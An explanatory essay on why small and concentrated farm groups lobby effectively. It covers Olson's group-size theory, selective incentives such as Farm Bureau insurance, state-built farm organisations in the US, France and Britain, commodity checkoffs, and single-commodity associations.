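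### What it costs to take part at all

Esteban and Ray assumed that a member can start contributing without any initial burden, and that giving the first minute or dollar is almost no sacrifice. Without these assumptions, the advantage of large groups can easily disappear.

If one member of the large group in this contest dropped out while everyone else carried on, the group's chance of winning would fall by a few millionths. After subtracting the cost of the effort, taking part is worth about half a cent to that member, compared with about $11 for a member of the small group. If members must spend even ten minutes finding out what the campaign is about, nobody in the large group has a financial reason to take part, and the group loses its 79 percent chance of winning. The problem is simpler with dues, because even the first dollar a member contributes costs that member a full dollar.

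Sandler (2015), in *Collective action: fifty years later*, listed participation costs among the main considerations that decide whether Olson's claims hold, along with rivalry, members' assumptions about how others will react, and the way individual efforts combine. In most lobbying, contributions add up. For some tasks, such as finding the legal argument that wins a case, only the best effort counts, so many weak efforts achieve nothing.

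A good organiser can reduce the problem when a campaign needs a fixed number of people. If 100 growers out of 1,000 must testify, and the organiser asks exactly 100, each of them knows that the campaign fails without them. Any grower for whom success is worth the trip then has a reason to go, even in a group of a million. But the organiser does not know who can easily make the trip, and growers can pretend to be busy so that someone else is asked. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey looked for the best arrangement under which members would answer honestly and then do what the organisation asked of them. They found that in large groups a very simple organisation built on volunteers can do as well as that arrangement. This helps a national farm lobby less, because one missing subscription seldom causes a campaign for a higher support price to fail.

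People in experiments contribute more than these calculations suggest. Participants typically divide some money between themselves and a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares out equally. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) ran such experiments with groups of up to 100 and found that large groups could still provide the collective good, as small ones did, although one person's contribution made almost no difference. This counts against Olson's assumption that members contribute only if their own contribution matters. But the participants were given money to allocate, and nobody had to find them or persuade them to join. A hundred people is also a tiny group compared with 1.9 million farms.

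The theory therefore supports Olson under narrower conditions than he claimed, but the political conclusion people draw from it has changed less. Pecorino's (2025) literature review, *Group size paradox*, describes Olson as concluding that concentrated interests are likely to beat diffuse ones.

### Levine's model of farm subsidies

The economist David Levine and his co-authors explain that advantage differently, using a model in which groups can overcome free riding, but only at a cost. In *Size, fungibility and the strength of lobbying organizations*, Levine and Modica (2016) assumed that each group faces a fixed cost per member of acting together.

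Levine used farm subsidies to explain the idea, according to the Public Affairs Council's *How Small Lobby Groups Defeat Larger Rivals*. Suppose taking part in a lobby takes a day's work a year. A taxpayer who would save half a day's wages by ending farm subsidies has no reason to join, but a farmer who gets a third of a year's income from them does. USDA's forecast of direct payments for 2026 comes to about $130 per American, so Levine's half a day is a reasonable guess.

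In a simple version of the model, a group of *n* members competing for a money prize *V* will pay at most *V* − *cn*, where *c* is the cost of involving one member. With *c* at $200 and a prize of $100 million, a group of 1,000 would pay up to $99.8 million and a group of 49,000 up to $90.2 million. The small group can always outbid the large one. The large group's greater wealth doesn't matter, because the winners can pay their lobbying bill out of the prize.

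Levine and Modica also found that the small group generally does best by limiting how much it asks for. If it asks for $9.8 million, the large group would have to spend that much to involve its 49,000 members, so it has no reason to fight. Each member of the small group then collects $9,800 without a contest.

This is a problem for anyone who measures farmers' power by transfers per farmer. If *c* stays at $200 for every non-farmer, farmers could take about $430 each before the others had a reason to resist at the 1916 farm share of 31.9 percent, and about $14,200 each at the 2017 share of 1.39 percent. But the total they could safely take per 100 people in the country rises only from about $13,600 to $19,700. Almost all of the thirty-three-fold increase per farmer comes from dividing a similar sum among fewer people. If a tenth of non-farmers could lobby for all the rest, each of these limits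 would fall by nine tenths.

The small group's advantage depends on the prize being money. A group seeking a civil right cannot use a share of it to pay a lobbyist, so its members must supply the effort themselves. In the 2016 version of the paper, the effort a group would supply for such a prize first rises with its size, because more members can do more, and then falls as the burden of involving them grows. The published version separates two cases. When one person's enjoyment of the prize takes nothing from another's, as with civil rights, the large group wins. When members have to share a prize that cannot be used to fund the lobbying for it, either group may win.

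Some evidence suggests that medium-sized groups do best at collective action, though it comes from forest monitoring rather than lobbying. *Group Size and Collective Action* compared 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that monitor community forests. Medium-sized villages were much better at monitoring than small or large ones. Small villages may have had too few people to keep watch, and large ones may have had trouble making everyone do their part, but 21 villages are too few to confirm this.

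Levine and Mattozzi (2020), in *Voter Turnout with Peer Punishment*, modelled elections in which parties set a social norm of voting and enforce it by having supporters monitor one another. The larger party always has the advantage when monitoring is easy, but the smaller party may have it when monitoring is hard. Voting takes an hour every few years, and neighbours can often see who went, whereas an association needs money every year and other members cannot see most payments. Being few could therefore make the same farmers weak in elections but strong in lobbying. Levine, Mattozzi and Modica (2025), in *Social Mechanisms and Political Economy*, treat lobbying and elections together.

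## How farm organisations recruit members: insurance, cooperatives and other private benefits

Olson's theory of large groups implies that American farmers should not have been able to sustain a national lobby. Yet the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm organisation, had more than 1.5 million members when he published his book in 1965. Olson argued that they had joined for reasons other than its lobbying.

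### Selective incentives and the by-product theory

Olson argued that a selective incentive, such as a members-only discount on car insurance, would attract a member only if it was worth more to that person than the contribution. If dues are $30 and the discount saves a farmer $20, joining leaves the farmer $10 worse off, so the discount is not enough to recruit them.

Penalties for not joining can also bring in members. American unions prospered once they dealt with employers, who could make membership a condition of the job, and many states required every practising lawyer to join the state bar association. But democracies seldom let a purely political organisation force people to join, and such an organisation has few benefits it can reserve for members. Olson's by-product theory therefore holds that a large group's lobby has to grow out of an organisation that does something else, such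 as bargaining with employers or selling insurance. The theory does not apply to privileged groups, which can lobby without such help.

According to the theory, a farmer joins an organisation if the yearly savings from using its businesses instead of the best alternative are greater than the dues. The value of the lobbying doesn't affect the decision, so it makes no difference how many other farmers share that benefit.

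### The Illinois companies

Olson's main example was the Illinois Agricultural Association, the state's branch of the Farm Bureau. He pieced its system together from the organisation's documents and from hundreds of interviews with farm leaders and members. (The Federation's research director commented on the account and thought parts of it mistaken or misleading.)

In an ordinary farm cooperative, the customers control the business and share its surplus through patronage dividends, which are proportional to what they buy. Donald Kirkpatrick, the Illinois association's lawyer, designed an arrangement in which the association held all the voting stock in a group of supply, marketing and insurance companies, so the lobbying body controlled the businesses instead of their customers. The casualty insurer sold only to people who were members or agreed to become members. The supply and marketing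 companies dealt with anyone but generally paid dividends only to members.

Suppose the association charges $20 a year in dues and the supply company pays members a 3 percent dividend on their purchases. A member who buys $4,000 of feed and fuel a year gets $120 back and ends up $100 ahead of a neighbour who buys the same goods at the same price without joining. The farmer has a reason to join even if he thinks the association's lobbying is useless.

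By 1951 the Illinois Farm Supply Company and its local affiliates had paid out more than $41.5 million in dividends. The casualty insurer had 337,000 policies in force, more than the number of farmers in the state, so some customers must have held several policies and many cannot have lived on farms. Olson reported that the association had come to include almost every farmer in Illinois.

His best evidence is a comparison with Iowa, the most similar state. In 1925 the Illinois association had a tenth fewer members than the Iowa Farm Bureau. By 1933 it had twice as many, and by 1938 its lead had grown. Both states sold into the same national markets, so national farm prices alone can't explain the gap. But Iowa was a centre of the farm strikes of the early 1930s, and farmers there may have stopped paying dues sooner or preferred more militant groups, which might explain some of the difference.

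In 1974 the economist George Stigler identified a gap in the by-product theory. If a farm organisation adds the cost of a lobby to the price of its feed, a rival without a lobby can sell the same feed for less. The organisation's businesses therefore need some advantage that rivals lack. Olson had partly recognised this, noting that cooperatives enjoyed favourable tax treatment and that Farm Bureau insurers may have profited because rural drivers spent less time in congested traffic. The lobby could also win tax breaks for the organisation's own companies. These advantages might not last, since ordinary insurers can also learn that rural drivers are cheap to insure.

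### Farm Bureau membership since the 1920s

Other states copied the Illinois model, and Olson credited it with most of the Federation's growth after 1933.

| Year | Members of the American Farm Bureau Federation |
|---|---|
| 1921 | 466,000 |
| 1933 | 163,000 |
| 1940 | 444,000 |
| 1944 | 828,000 |
| 1947 | 1,275,000 |
| From 1953 | more than 1.5 million |
| 2025 | nearly 6 million member families |

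In 1933 the Federation had about one member for every forty farms. By 1947 it had about one for every five, while the number of farms had fallen. Olson pointed out that the Federation's lobbying record does not fit these changes in membership. In the 1920s it lost members even though it helped pass several laws that farmers liked. Later it seems to have grown fastest when its policies were least popular, judging by polls and elections.

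Other conditions changed along with the businesses between 1933 and 1947. Farm incomes recovered from the Depression and then rose steeply during the war, so farmers could better afford dues. For some of the 1930s, membership also helped farmers deal with the county agents, the government-funded advisers who were then administering federal farm payments. Several things could explain a rise in national membership, so the comparison between Illinois and Iowa is more useful.

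Farm organisations without businesses found it harder to recruit members. The National Farmers Organization struggled to recruit, though it advertised that it "insures your income instead of your car", a dig at the Farm Bureau. The American Agriculture Movement, founded in 1977, set up local groups much like the county Farm Bureaus but did not emphasise services, and it never built a comparable membership.

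### How the Farmers Union collected dues

The National Farmers Union, which was strongest in the Great Plains, made joining even easier. Cooperatives associated with it normally subtracted the dues from a farmer's patronage dividend, so a farmer due $120 might receive $100 and a membership. Farmers became members by shopping at the cooperative, whereas in the Illinois system they had to join to get the dividend. The cooperatives also normally paid 5 percent of their earnings into an "Educational Fund", which the Farmers Union spent on lobbying and organising.

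The deduction does not explain how members with different politics stayed together. The Farmers Union was a liberal organisation with many members in traditionally Republican states. According to *The National Farmers Union*, its leaders managed this by presenting the organisation as politically neutral, lobbying both parties and concentrating on farm issues, while teaching members its ideology and appealing to their "enlightened self-interest". Olson would have expected most members to tolerate the politics for the sake of the dividend. The effort the leaders put into persuasion suggests they did not want to rely on the dividend.

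### Income that does not depend on the number of farmers

A farm organisation that relies on services can maintain its budget even as the number of farmers falls. One reason is that when one farmer buys out another, the combined farm still needs feed, fuel and insurance. The remaining farmer's saving *S* may double, which would let the organisation charge higher dues without losing the member. Very large farms may weaken this effect by buying directly from manufacturers.

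The organisation can also sell to people who don't farm. Suppose it has 100,000 farmers who each pay $50, for a total of $5 million. Half of them then leave farming, and 100,000 other people join at the same dues to buy car insurance. The budget rises to $7.5 million, and the money available for each remaining farmer rises from $50 to $150. A farm organisation can therefore have more money per farmer as the number of farmers falls, even if free riding among farmers doesn't decrease.

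The Farm Bureau has nearly 6 million member families in 2,800 county bureaus, according to its *2025 Impact Report* (2025). Even if every one of the country's 1.9 million farms had supplied a member family, about four million families, two thirds of the total, would have come from elsewhere. Some farms may support two member families, but many farms surely don't belong at all. *Amber Waves of Gain*, a report by Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group hostile to the Farm Bureau, also concluded that most members came from outside farming when the claimed membership was 4.9 million, and described most of them as customers of the organisation's insurers and other businesses. The farm count supports the conclusion about outside members without relying on the group's account.

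State organisations own or control most of the businesses. The Texas Observer (1985) counted four insurance companies and a cash fund among the Texas Farm Bureau's affiliates, with combined sales of more than $600 million. The insurers covered more than 450,000 cars and the lives of 156,000 Texans. Another company sold members tyres, batteries and tillage tools. Only Farm Bureau members could use these services.

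The lobbying itself is cheap by comparison. The Federation spent $2.12 million on lobbying in 2022, according to Surf Wiki's copy of Wikipedia's article on the organisation. That is about 36 cents per member, or a little over a dollar per American farm. The figure leaves out the state organisations' lobbying and much of the work that supports lobbying, such as research and publicity.

### Whether members also join for the politics

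Later researchers found that Olson's theory went too far in giving lobbying no part in the decision to join. Hansen (1985), in *The Political Economy of Group Membership*, studied changes over time in the membership of the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and a home builders' association, and found that political benefits mattered to people when they felt threatened. According to adambrown.info's summary of the article, *Hansen the political economy of group membership*, subsidies did more to attract people when their incomes were lower.

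Threats to farmers' incomes do not always bring in members. The Farm Bureau lost nearly two thirds of its members between 1921 and 1933, as farm prices collapsed. Farmers had few federal payments to defend before 1933, and many could not afford the dues. A threat may bring people in only when they have a benefit to lose and enough cash to join.

The same summary implies that a person might choose the Farm Bureau's insurance over another company's because of the Bureau's politics. If two insurers charge the same, even a mild preference is enough to decide the choice, and a customer who cares more might pay a few dollars extra. That would partly answer Stigler, because a rival without a lobby could not offer those customers the same thing. It would also make it hard to tell from membership figures who joined for insurance and who joined for the cause.

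The political scientist Terry Moe, in *The Organization of Interests* (1980), questioned Olson's assumption that members know how little their own dues achieve. In the group of 40,000 producers, each pays $25 towards a campaign worth $1,250 to each of them. A producer who thinks that his $25 raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points expects to gain $25 from paying, so he breaks even. His estimate is far too high, since one payment in 40,000 barely matters, but many people overestimate the effect of their own vote in the same way. Moe also surveyed members of economic associations in Minnesota, including the Farm Bureau and the Farmers Union, and many gave politics as a reason for belonging.

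Survey answers of this sort probably overstate the role of politics, because supporting family farms sounds like a better reason to join than cheap car insurance. Experiments that vary the offer give stronger evidence. Palmer-Rubin, Garay and Poertner, in *Incentives for Organizational Participation*, showed 1,400 people in two Mexican states a flier for a new local interest organisation, with one of four appeals chosen at random. They found strong evidence that selective material benefits attracted recruits. Responding to a flier is much easier than paying dues every year, and the participants were not American farmers, but random assignment rules out the possibility that keener people were shown the better offer.

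None of this explains who sets up the services, since an insurance company is expensive to start and a latent group cannot pay for one before it has organised. Robert Salisbury's *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969) treats organisers as entrepreneurs who invest time or money in a set of benefits and offer them to members in return for dues. The group survives as long as members find the benefits worth the dues and the organiser earns enough to carry on. Any surplus can go into lobbying, including for causes the organiser favours. Kirkpatrick fits this description well, as do the founders of the many farm groups that collapsed within a few years, perhaps because they offered members too little.

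### Insurance customers and political influence

Members who join for insurance give a farm lobby money, local offices and a large membership figure to cite to legislators. They bring few votes, because a suburban driver who joined for car insurance is unlikely to vote on the basis of farm policy. This is a weakness if legislators respond mainly to voters. Bellemare and Carnes (2013) studied congressional votes from 1999 to 2009 and the scores that the Farm Bureau gave each legislator. They found that electoral incentives explained much of the variation in support for agricultural protection, and that lobbying and legislators' own preferences also played a part. Insurance income pays for lobbying but probably does little to strengthen legislators' electoral incentives to support farmers.

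A farm group that recruits members well may also still fail to get the policies it wants. *The influence of farm interest groups in the agricultural policy-making process* applied Salisbury's theory to relations between lobbyists and policy makers, using the testimony of 68 groups on a 1976 spending bill and 44 groups on the 1977 farm bill. The theory described those relations well, but neither the benefits exchanged nor the groups' characteristics and lobbying methods generally explained which groups reached their goals.

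Farmers formally set the Farm Bureau's policy positions, which farmer and rancher delegates vote on each January. The Farm Bureau lists among its achievements for 2025 increases of 10 to 21 percent in the reference prices for major crops, the price levels below which federal programmes start to pay growers. A member who only has a car insurance policy gets nothing from these increases and pays a little towards them in tax. Minnesota Farm Bureau offers prospective members discounts and tells them that its efforts benefit all the state's families.

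Members who join for the insurance have only a weak reason to leave if they dislike the organisation's politics. If the insurance saves a member $60 a year and dues are $40, he will stay unless avoiding those politics is worth more than $20 a year to him. Olson thought this explained how some lobbies could take positions that their own members disliked. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism's *The reach of county, state farm bureaus extends beyond ag policy* found state farm bureaus in nine Midwestern states backing political and social causes with little or no connection to farming. Some members had left for other farm groups, but the insurance savings allow leaders to lose a few members and still continue backing these causes.

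The businesses also have their own interests. According to Surf Wiki, the Federation has lobbied for federal subsidies to crop insurance, which affiliated companies sell. Farmers also gain from those subsidies, so their interests align with the businesses' in this case, but the two can diverge. In 1985, The Texas Observer reported, the Texas Farm Bureau was lobbying against pesticide regulation while its mutual insurance company owned shares in Monsanto and Union Carbide. Many farmers opposed the same regulation, so it is unclear from the lobbying alone whether the shares made any difference.

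## Governments that built farm organisations

Someone has to pay to set up a farm organisation before it has members or sells services. For the American Farm Bureau, much of that money came from taxpayers. Olson described the Bureau as "created by the government", which sets it apart from the farmers' movements that came and went before 1914.

### County agents and the first farm bureaus

Under the Smith-Lever Act of 1914, the federal government agreed to share the cost of county agents with the states. The agents' first job was to teach farmers the methods that agricultural colleges had developed. Many states would not pay for an agent until a county's farmers had formed an association to show that they wanted one. These associations became known as farm bureaus.

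Bureau members received technical publications by post and got the agent's help first, while other farmers got it last or not at all. The agent also had a reason to recruit members, since his job often depended on keeping the bureau going.

Federal spending on extension work rose steeply during the First World War, when the government wanted more food. *A History of Agricultural Extension Work* (True, 1928) puts the total from all sources at $3.6 million in 1915 and $14.6 million in 1919. By then about 2,200 counties had an agent, at an average cost of $3,600 each, or about $8 million a year in total, some of it contributed by farmers. The national federation's entire income in 1921 was about $241,000. No farm group of the time could have paid for a full-time organiser in most of the country's farming counties.

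Alfred True ran the USDA office that oversaw the county agents. In 1917 his staff drafted model constitutions for county, state and national farm bureaus. Under the national one, the bureau's leaders would have directed its programme jointly with True. The farm bureaus had been the department's partners in teaching, but the delegates who founded the American Farm Bureau Federation in Chicago in November 1919 gave it the wider purpose of promoting and representing farmers' business and economic interests. It soon began lobbying from a legislative office in Washington. True kept a non-voting seat on its executive committee.

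### The agreement of 1921

Rival farm groups and merchants complained to Congress that public employees were working for one private organisation. James Howard, the federation's president, made matters worse at New Year 1921 by telling the agents that they were the "strong right arm" of the federation. A House committee held hearings, and in April 1921 Howard and True signed a memorandum that required agents to serve all farmers, members or not, and barred them from organising farm bureaus, running membership campaigns or collecting dues.

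The agent's advice had been a selective incentive, and the agreement turned it into something much closer to a collective good. Olson blamed this change for the federation's loss of members up to 1933. True instead blamed the farm depression for the Illinois association's fall from a peak of 106,413 members to below 70,000. He had signed the agreement, so he had little reason to blame it, but agents did keep helping the bureaus for years, though less openly, which fits his explanation.

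The size of the loss is uncertain too. Olson gave 466,000 members for 1921, while the federation's secretary claimed 967,279 that November. Each state was supposed to pay the federation 50 cents a member, so the federation's income for the year would correspond to about 483,000 members. Olson's figure is therefore probably close to the number whose dues reached the national office.

The government revived the Farm Bureau in 1933, when it needed people in every county to run the Agricultural Adjustment Act and only the county agents were in place. The agents administered the limits on planting and the size of each farmer's subsidy cheque, so many farmers thought it wise to belong to the agents' organisation. Olson mentioned stories of cheques arriving in the same envelope as a bill for dues, but thought them exceptional. Within a few years the Roosevelt administration had moved the work to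 committees of farmers elected by their neighbours. Olson reported that these committeemen grew into an informal farm organisation, which often opposed the Farm Bureau.

By 1938 the Farm Bureau was strong enough to oppose USDA. That year the department expanded a programme in which farmers and officials planned policy together. Gilbert (1996), in *Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy*, wrote that larger and wealthier farmers, and the Farm Bureau above all, saw it as a threat to their control over farm policy. Conservatives in Congress cut off the programme's funding, and it had ended by mid-1942.

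The political scientist Grant McConnell made the classic case against this system in *The Decline of Agrarian Democracy* (1953). He argued that the Farm Bureau, USDA and the agricultural colleges had formed a single power structure that served better-off farmers and mainly sought to preserve itself, whereas the Populists of the 1890s had claimed to speak for ordinary people in general. Much of the book covers the campaign against the Farm Security Administration, a New Deal agency that lent money to poor farmers and tenants. In 1954 the Secretary of Agriculture forbade department employees to recruit for farm organisations or accept office space from them. By then the Farm Bureau no longer needed the help, because its insurance and cooperatives brought in members.

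### Co-management in France

France went further and gave farm unions a share in running policy. Political scientists call this corporatism, where the state gives one organisation a recognised role in making or running its sector's policy. French farmers call their version *cogestion*, or co-management, often as an insult.

France's main farm union is the Fédération nationale des syndicats d'exploitants agricoles (FNSEA), founded in 1946. It is allied with a young farmers' union, Jeunes Agriculteurs. In the early 1960s the government wanted fewer, larger and more modern farms. It needed local leaders who could persuade farmers to accept that policy, though many of them would have to leave the land. In return, the unions got regular access to ministers and seats on the bodies that decided who could buy land or get cheap loans. A farmer who wanted either had good reason to stay on friendly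 terms with the union's local officers.

For about two decades the government dealt only with these two unions, although rivals existed. The Socialist government elected in 1981 recognised other unions, and since then unions have tested their strength in elections to the chambers of agriculture. These public bodies, mostly one per department, advise farmers and represent them to the state, and are funded partly by a tax on farmland. Their members serve six-year terms, and each union's public funding depends on its election results.

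The voting rules favour the list that comes first, which takes half the farmers' seats outright and a proportional share of the rest. The 2025 result in the Var, on the Mediterranean coast, shows the effect. DRAAF PACA's *Élections 2025 des membres des chambres d'agriculture* (2025) gives the votes and the final seats. The other columns are calculated from the rules, using the highest-average method to share out seats.

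| List | Votes | Bonus seats | Share of the other 9 | Total seats | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNSEA and Jeunes Agriculteurs | 760 (50.5%) | 9 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Coordination rurale | 398 (26.5%) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Confédération paysanne | 346 (23.0%) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Half the votes brought more than three quarters of the seats. In the Paris region, the FNSEA's list won 32 of 38 seats with 66.6 percent of the vote, according to the Chambre d'agriculture d'Île-de-France's *Les résultats officiels publiés par le Ministère de l'agriculture*. Deputies who proposed a bill in the Assemblée nationale called the seat bonus increasingly unpopular. They also cited a complaint by the left-wing union Confédération paysanne that the chambers had run much of the 2025 vote themselves, although members of the FNSEA's lists led nearly all the chambers and were often candidates.

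These rules did not stop the FNSEA from losing ground. Its alliance took 53.4 percent of the vote in 2013 and about 54.9 percent in 2019, according to provisional figures in Agra's *Élections aux chambres d'agriculture 2019* (2019). In January 2025 it took 46.7 percent, according to AFP's *Arnaud Rousseau candidat à un deuxième mandat* (2026). The Coordination rurale, a union known for rough protests, rose from about 20 percent to nearly 30. It now chairs 11 of the 101 chambers, up from three, according to CNews' *La Coordination rurale élit son nouveau président* (2025). The Confédération paysanne stayed at 20 percent but won the chair in the Ardèche for the first time, according to Brunetti's *Election à la Chambre d'Agriculture* (2025).

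The FNSEA's vice-president called the result a vote of anger. He contrasted it with the farm social-insurance elections later in 2025, in which the Coordination rurale won only 2.9 percent of the seats (Jeunes Agriculteurs, 2025). That comparison is weak because rival unions had candidates in only 25 departments.

The FNSEA still has influence with the government. After large protests in January 2026, the prime minister promised an emergency farm law on water, wolves and pesticides, among other things. AFP's *"Convivialité" et présidentielle en vue* (2026) noted that these subjects matched the union's demands. It is less clear how much the union will get, since its president, Arnaud Rousseau, said in February that the government had not even produced an outline of the law.

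Winning chambers has also changed the Coordination rurale. During 2025 its national leaders calmed the protests, talked more with the ministry and tried to bring their chambers together. Members in the south-west then accused the leaders of *cogestion*, the charge they had always made against the FNSEA. When one local leader demanded that the national union pay €50,000 in fines for damage protesters had done, its president, Véronique Le Floc'h, replied that public money was not meant for fines.

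### The National Farmers' Union in England and Wales

The British government recognised a farm union that already existed. The National Farmers' Union (NFU), founded in 1908, had always relied on voluntary dues. The Agriculture Act of 1947 guaranteed prices for the main farm products and required ministers to consult producers' representatives in a yearly review of those prices. The Act did not name the NFU, but ministers treated it as the representative of farmers in England and Wales.

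During rationing, ministers wanted more home-grown food. They needed reliable figures on farm costs and wanted someone who could defend the outcome of the talks to farmers. The NFU gained representation in those talks, which no other farm group could offer its members. Welsh farmers who thought the NFU neglected them founded the Farmers' Union of Wales in 1955, but the government did not recognise it until 1978.

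Ministers consulted the NFU but did not have to agree with it. In several years the union refused to endorse the review, and the government imposed its prices anyway. When Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973, decisions on most farm prices moved to Brussels. The NFU kept its leading position, unlike the Farm Bureau, which lost part of its government help and most of its members in the 1920s. The two cases differed in several ways, above all in the state of farm incomes, but the NFU had also relied on dues long before ministers needed it.

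### Levies that every producer must pay

Governments can also help farmers by collecting money for them. In the United States, a checkoff is a compulsory levy on sales of one commodity. It pays for research and for advertising campaigns such as "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Ranchers pay $1 for each head of cattle they sell, and soybean growers pay half a percent of the price.

Olson's theory explains why producers might vote for a levy that few of them would pay voluntarily. Suppose a campaign returns $3 to cattle producers as a group for every dollar spent. A rancher with a thousandth of the herd who gives $100 gets back only 30 cents, so he has little reason to give. If everyone must pay in proportion to sales, others contribute $99,900 alongside his $100, and he gets back $300. In 1988 American cattle producers voted nearly four to one to keep their levy compulsory.

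The law forbids the boards that manage most of these levies to spend the money on influencing government policy, except to recommend changes to the levy programme itself. But they can hire trade associations that lobby with other funds, such as the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, the main contractor for the beef levy. For example, an association that raises $1 million in dues and needs $1 million for its offices and staff has nothing left for lobbying. If it wins a promotion contract that properly covers 60 percent of those costs, it can spend $600,000 of its dues on lobbying without using any levy money for politics.

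Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Cory Booker, a Democrat, have tried to close this gap with the Opportunities for Fairness in Farming Act, which would stop the boards from contracting with organisations that lobby on farm policy. The Senate rejected a similar amendment in 2018. The trade associations have a strong interest in stopping such a rule, while most individual producers pay too little to spend much time fighting for it.

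Producers cannot always end a levy by voting against it. In 2000, 53 percent of American pork producers who voted chose to abolish their levy, but a new administration settled with the producers' association the next year and kept it. In Britain, potato and horticulture growers voted against their levies in 2021, and the government ended the levies.

Some ranchers argued that making them pay for advertising they disliked violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) because it considered the beef advertisements the government's own speech. Legally, then, ranchers are paying for a government programme, although they tend to think of the levy as their own money.

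### Did farmers capture the state, or the state the farmers?

McConnell's book supports the view that organised farmers took over the part of government that was supposed to regulate and teach them. The opposite view is that governments organised farmers for their own purposes, such as producing more food, spreading modern methods and having someone to administer their programmes. Both views explain why officials and farm leaders work closely together, so their cooperation is poor evidence for either. Cases in which officials and farm leaders wanted different things are more useful.

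The American planning programme is the best case for capture, since it ended as the Farm Bureau wanted. But the Farm Bureau beat a government department by allying with conservatives in Congress, who had their own reasons to cut a New Deal agency. In 1921 the Farm Bureau had to give up much of the agents' help when Congress objected. British ministers repeatedly overruled the NFU on prices. The French government kept two unions as its only partners for about twenty years, then ended their monopoly after an election. These cases suggest that a farm organisation can usually block a threat to its position if it has allies in the legislature, but struggles to keep privileges that elected politicians want to remove.

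Farm leaders could also use state support against other farmers. The Farm Bureau opposed the agency that lent to tenants, and the NFU took part in the price talks for more than twenty years while the Welsh union was excluded. Where farmers captured the state, those who did so were often a minority of farmers.

This kind of help also depends much less on the number of farmers than dues do. A ministry that wants one partner for each sector needs one whether the sector has two million farmers or two hundred thousand. In France the tax that supports the chambers falls on land, which remains when farmers leave. The FNSEA's alliance won 14 of the 18 farmers' seats in the Var with 760 votes.

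## From general farm organisations to single-commodity associations

French ministers dealt with one pair of allied unions for two decades. Members of the US Congress had more groups to choose from, and from the 1950s they increasingly took advice on farm programmes from associations whose members all grew the same crop or raised the same animal. "The farm lobby" in Washington can therefore mean either the Farm Bureau, which claims to speak for all farmers, or a single-commodity association such as one for cotton growers.

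### How the Farm Bureau lost its lead

In *Gaining Access*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen traced the change through congressional hearings, interviews, oral histories and farm newspapers. He argued that legislators, unsure which positions will help them win re-election, consult lobbyists who can tell them what voters want and will praise them back home, but can work closely with only a few.

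For about two decades Congress turned first to the Farm Bureau. Ed O'Neal, an Alabama cotton farmer and its president until 1947, pushed Congress for higher support prices and stricter limits on production, according to TIME's *A Responsible Lobby*. Later leaders supported subsidies less than many farmers did, and they looked too close to the Republican administration of the 1950s. FEE's *Gaining Access* (1992), a review of Hansen's book by a critic of farm subsidies, gives this as the reason Congress turned to groups such as the dairymen, who defended the existing programmes. Because the Farm Bureau wanted to cut support, it could tell a senator little about how wheat growers would react to a cut.

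In 1964 the Farm Bureau expelled three leaders of its Webster County, Nebraska, branch after they challenged the organisation's refusal to back wheat price supports, according to an opinion column in High Country News.

Farms were also becoming more specialised, and Living History Farm's *Ag Lobbies Washington* gives this as the reason growers formed single-commodity associations. The average American farm produced about five commodities in 1900 and little more than one a century later. A lobby that balanced the interests of corn, hog, milk and egg producers was useful to a farmer who sold all four, but not to one who sold only corn. Many farmers now belong to both kinds of organisation, according to Choices' *The Making of a Farm Bill*.

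Several commodity associations were founded before the Farm Bureau's decline. The cattle producers' association dates from 1898, the milk producers' from 1916 and the soybean growers' from 1920. The change after 1950 came partly from new associations, for wheat in 1950 and corn in 1957, and partly from Congress paying more attention to the old ones.

### Smaller groups, but not small ones

*National Policy Efforts by Commodity and General Farm Organizations* (Wilcox and Carpenter, 2008) offers some evidence on whether growers organise better once they split up by crop. It uses the 2005 or 2006 tax filings of nine American farm organisations and interviews with people at each. Two state soybean associations requested the study. The last column of the table below shows an association's dues divided by the number of farms that produced its commodity in 2002.

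| Association | Farms | Paid staff | Dues and assessments | Dues per farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cotton Council | 24,805 | 73 | $12.3 million | $495 |
| National Pork Producers Council | 82,028 | 39 | $1.1 million | $13 |
| National Association of Wheat Growers | 169,528 | 5 | $882,000 | $5 |
| American Soybean Association | 317,611 | 21 | $824,000 | $3 |
| National Corn Growers Association | 348,590 | 36 | $622,000 | $2 |
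| National Cattlemen's Beef Association | 796,436 | 150 | $3.2 million | $4 |

Except for beef, the more farms a commodity had, the less its association collected, both in total and per farm, as Olson's group-size paradox predicts. Cotton farms had more at stake than corn farms, but not enough to explain the difference in dues. The average cotton farm's crop was worth about $194,000, two and a half times the average corn farm's, while the cotton council's dues per farm were nearly 280 times the corn association's.

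Much of the cotton money may not come from farmers, since the council's members also include ginners, merchants, warehouses and textile mills. But even if growers had supplied only a tenth of the dues, that would still be about $50 a farm. Some associations can also spend more than they collect in dues. The corn growers' total revenue was $8.8 million, and state boards that collect levies on corn invest in the association.

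None of these groups is small in Olson's sense, not even the 25,000 cotton farms, so splitting up by crop does little to reduce free riding. Dairy is a partial exception, because the National Milk Producers Federation is made up mainly of 31 cooperatives, which sell most of the country's milk. In 2005 the federation took in $91 million in dues and assessments while running a voluntary scheme to support milk prices by retiring whole herds and subsidising exports. Individual farmers had struggled to hold back output in the strikes of the 1960s, but 31 cooperatives can see which of them has not paid.

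For most crops, growers benefit from having their own association because its members agree. Wheat growers can lobby without first settling their differences with hog farmers, and their staff can learn one programme thoroughly. This knowledge matters in Congress because each commodity's programme has its own rules and vocabulary, and few legislators know them all.

### Olson on narrow and encompassing organisations

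In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson turned from how groups organise to how they affect the economy. Suppose the members of what he called a narrow organisation earn 1 percent of national income. They keep everything the organisation wins for them but bear only about 1 percent of any resulting fall in national output. They therefore gain from a policy that brings them $1 million as long as it costs the economy less than about $100 million.

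The members of an encompassing organisation earn a large part of national income. If they earn a third of it, they lose from a policy that gives them $1 million once it costs the economy more than $3 million. Their leaders therefore have a reason to seek less wasteful transfers or to drop the request.

By this standard, even an organisation of every American farmer would be narrow, since farming produces only about 1 percent of national income. It would have little more reason than a corn association to worry about what food buyers pay, though it would have a reason to worry about other farmers.

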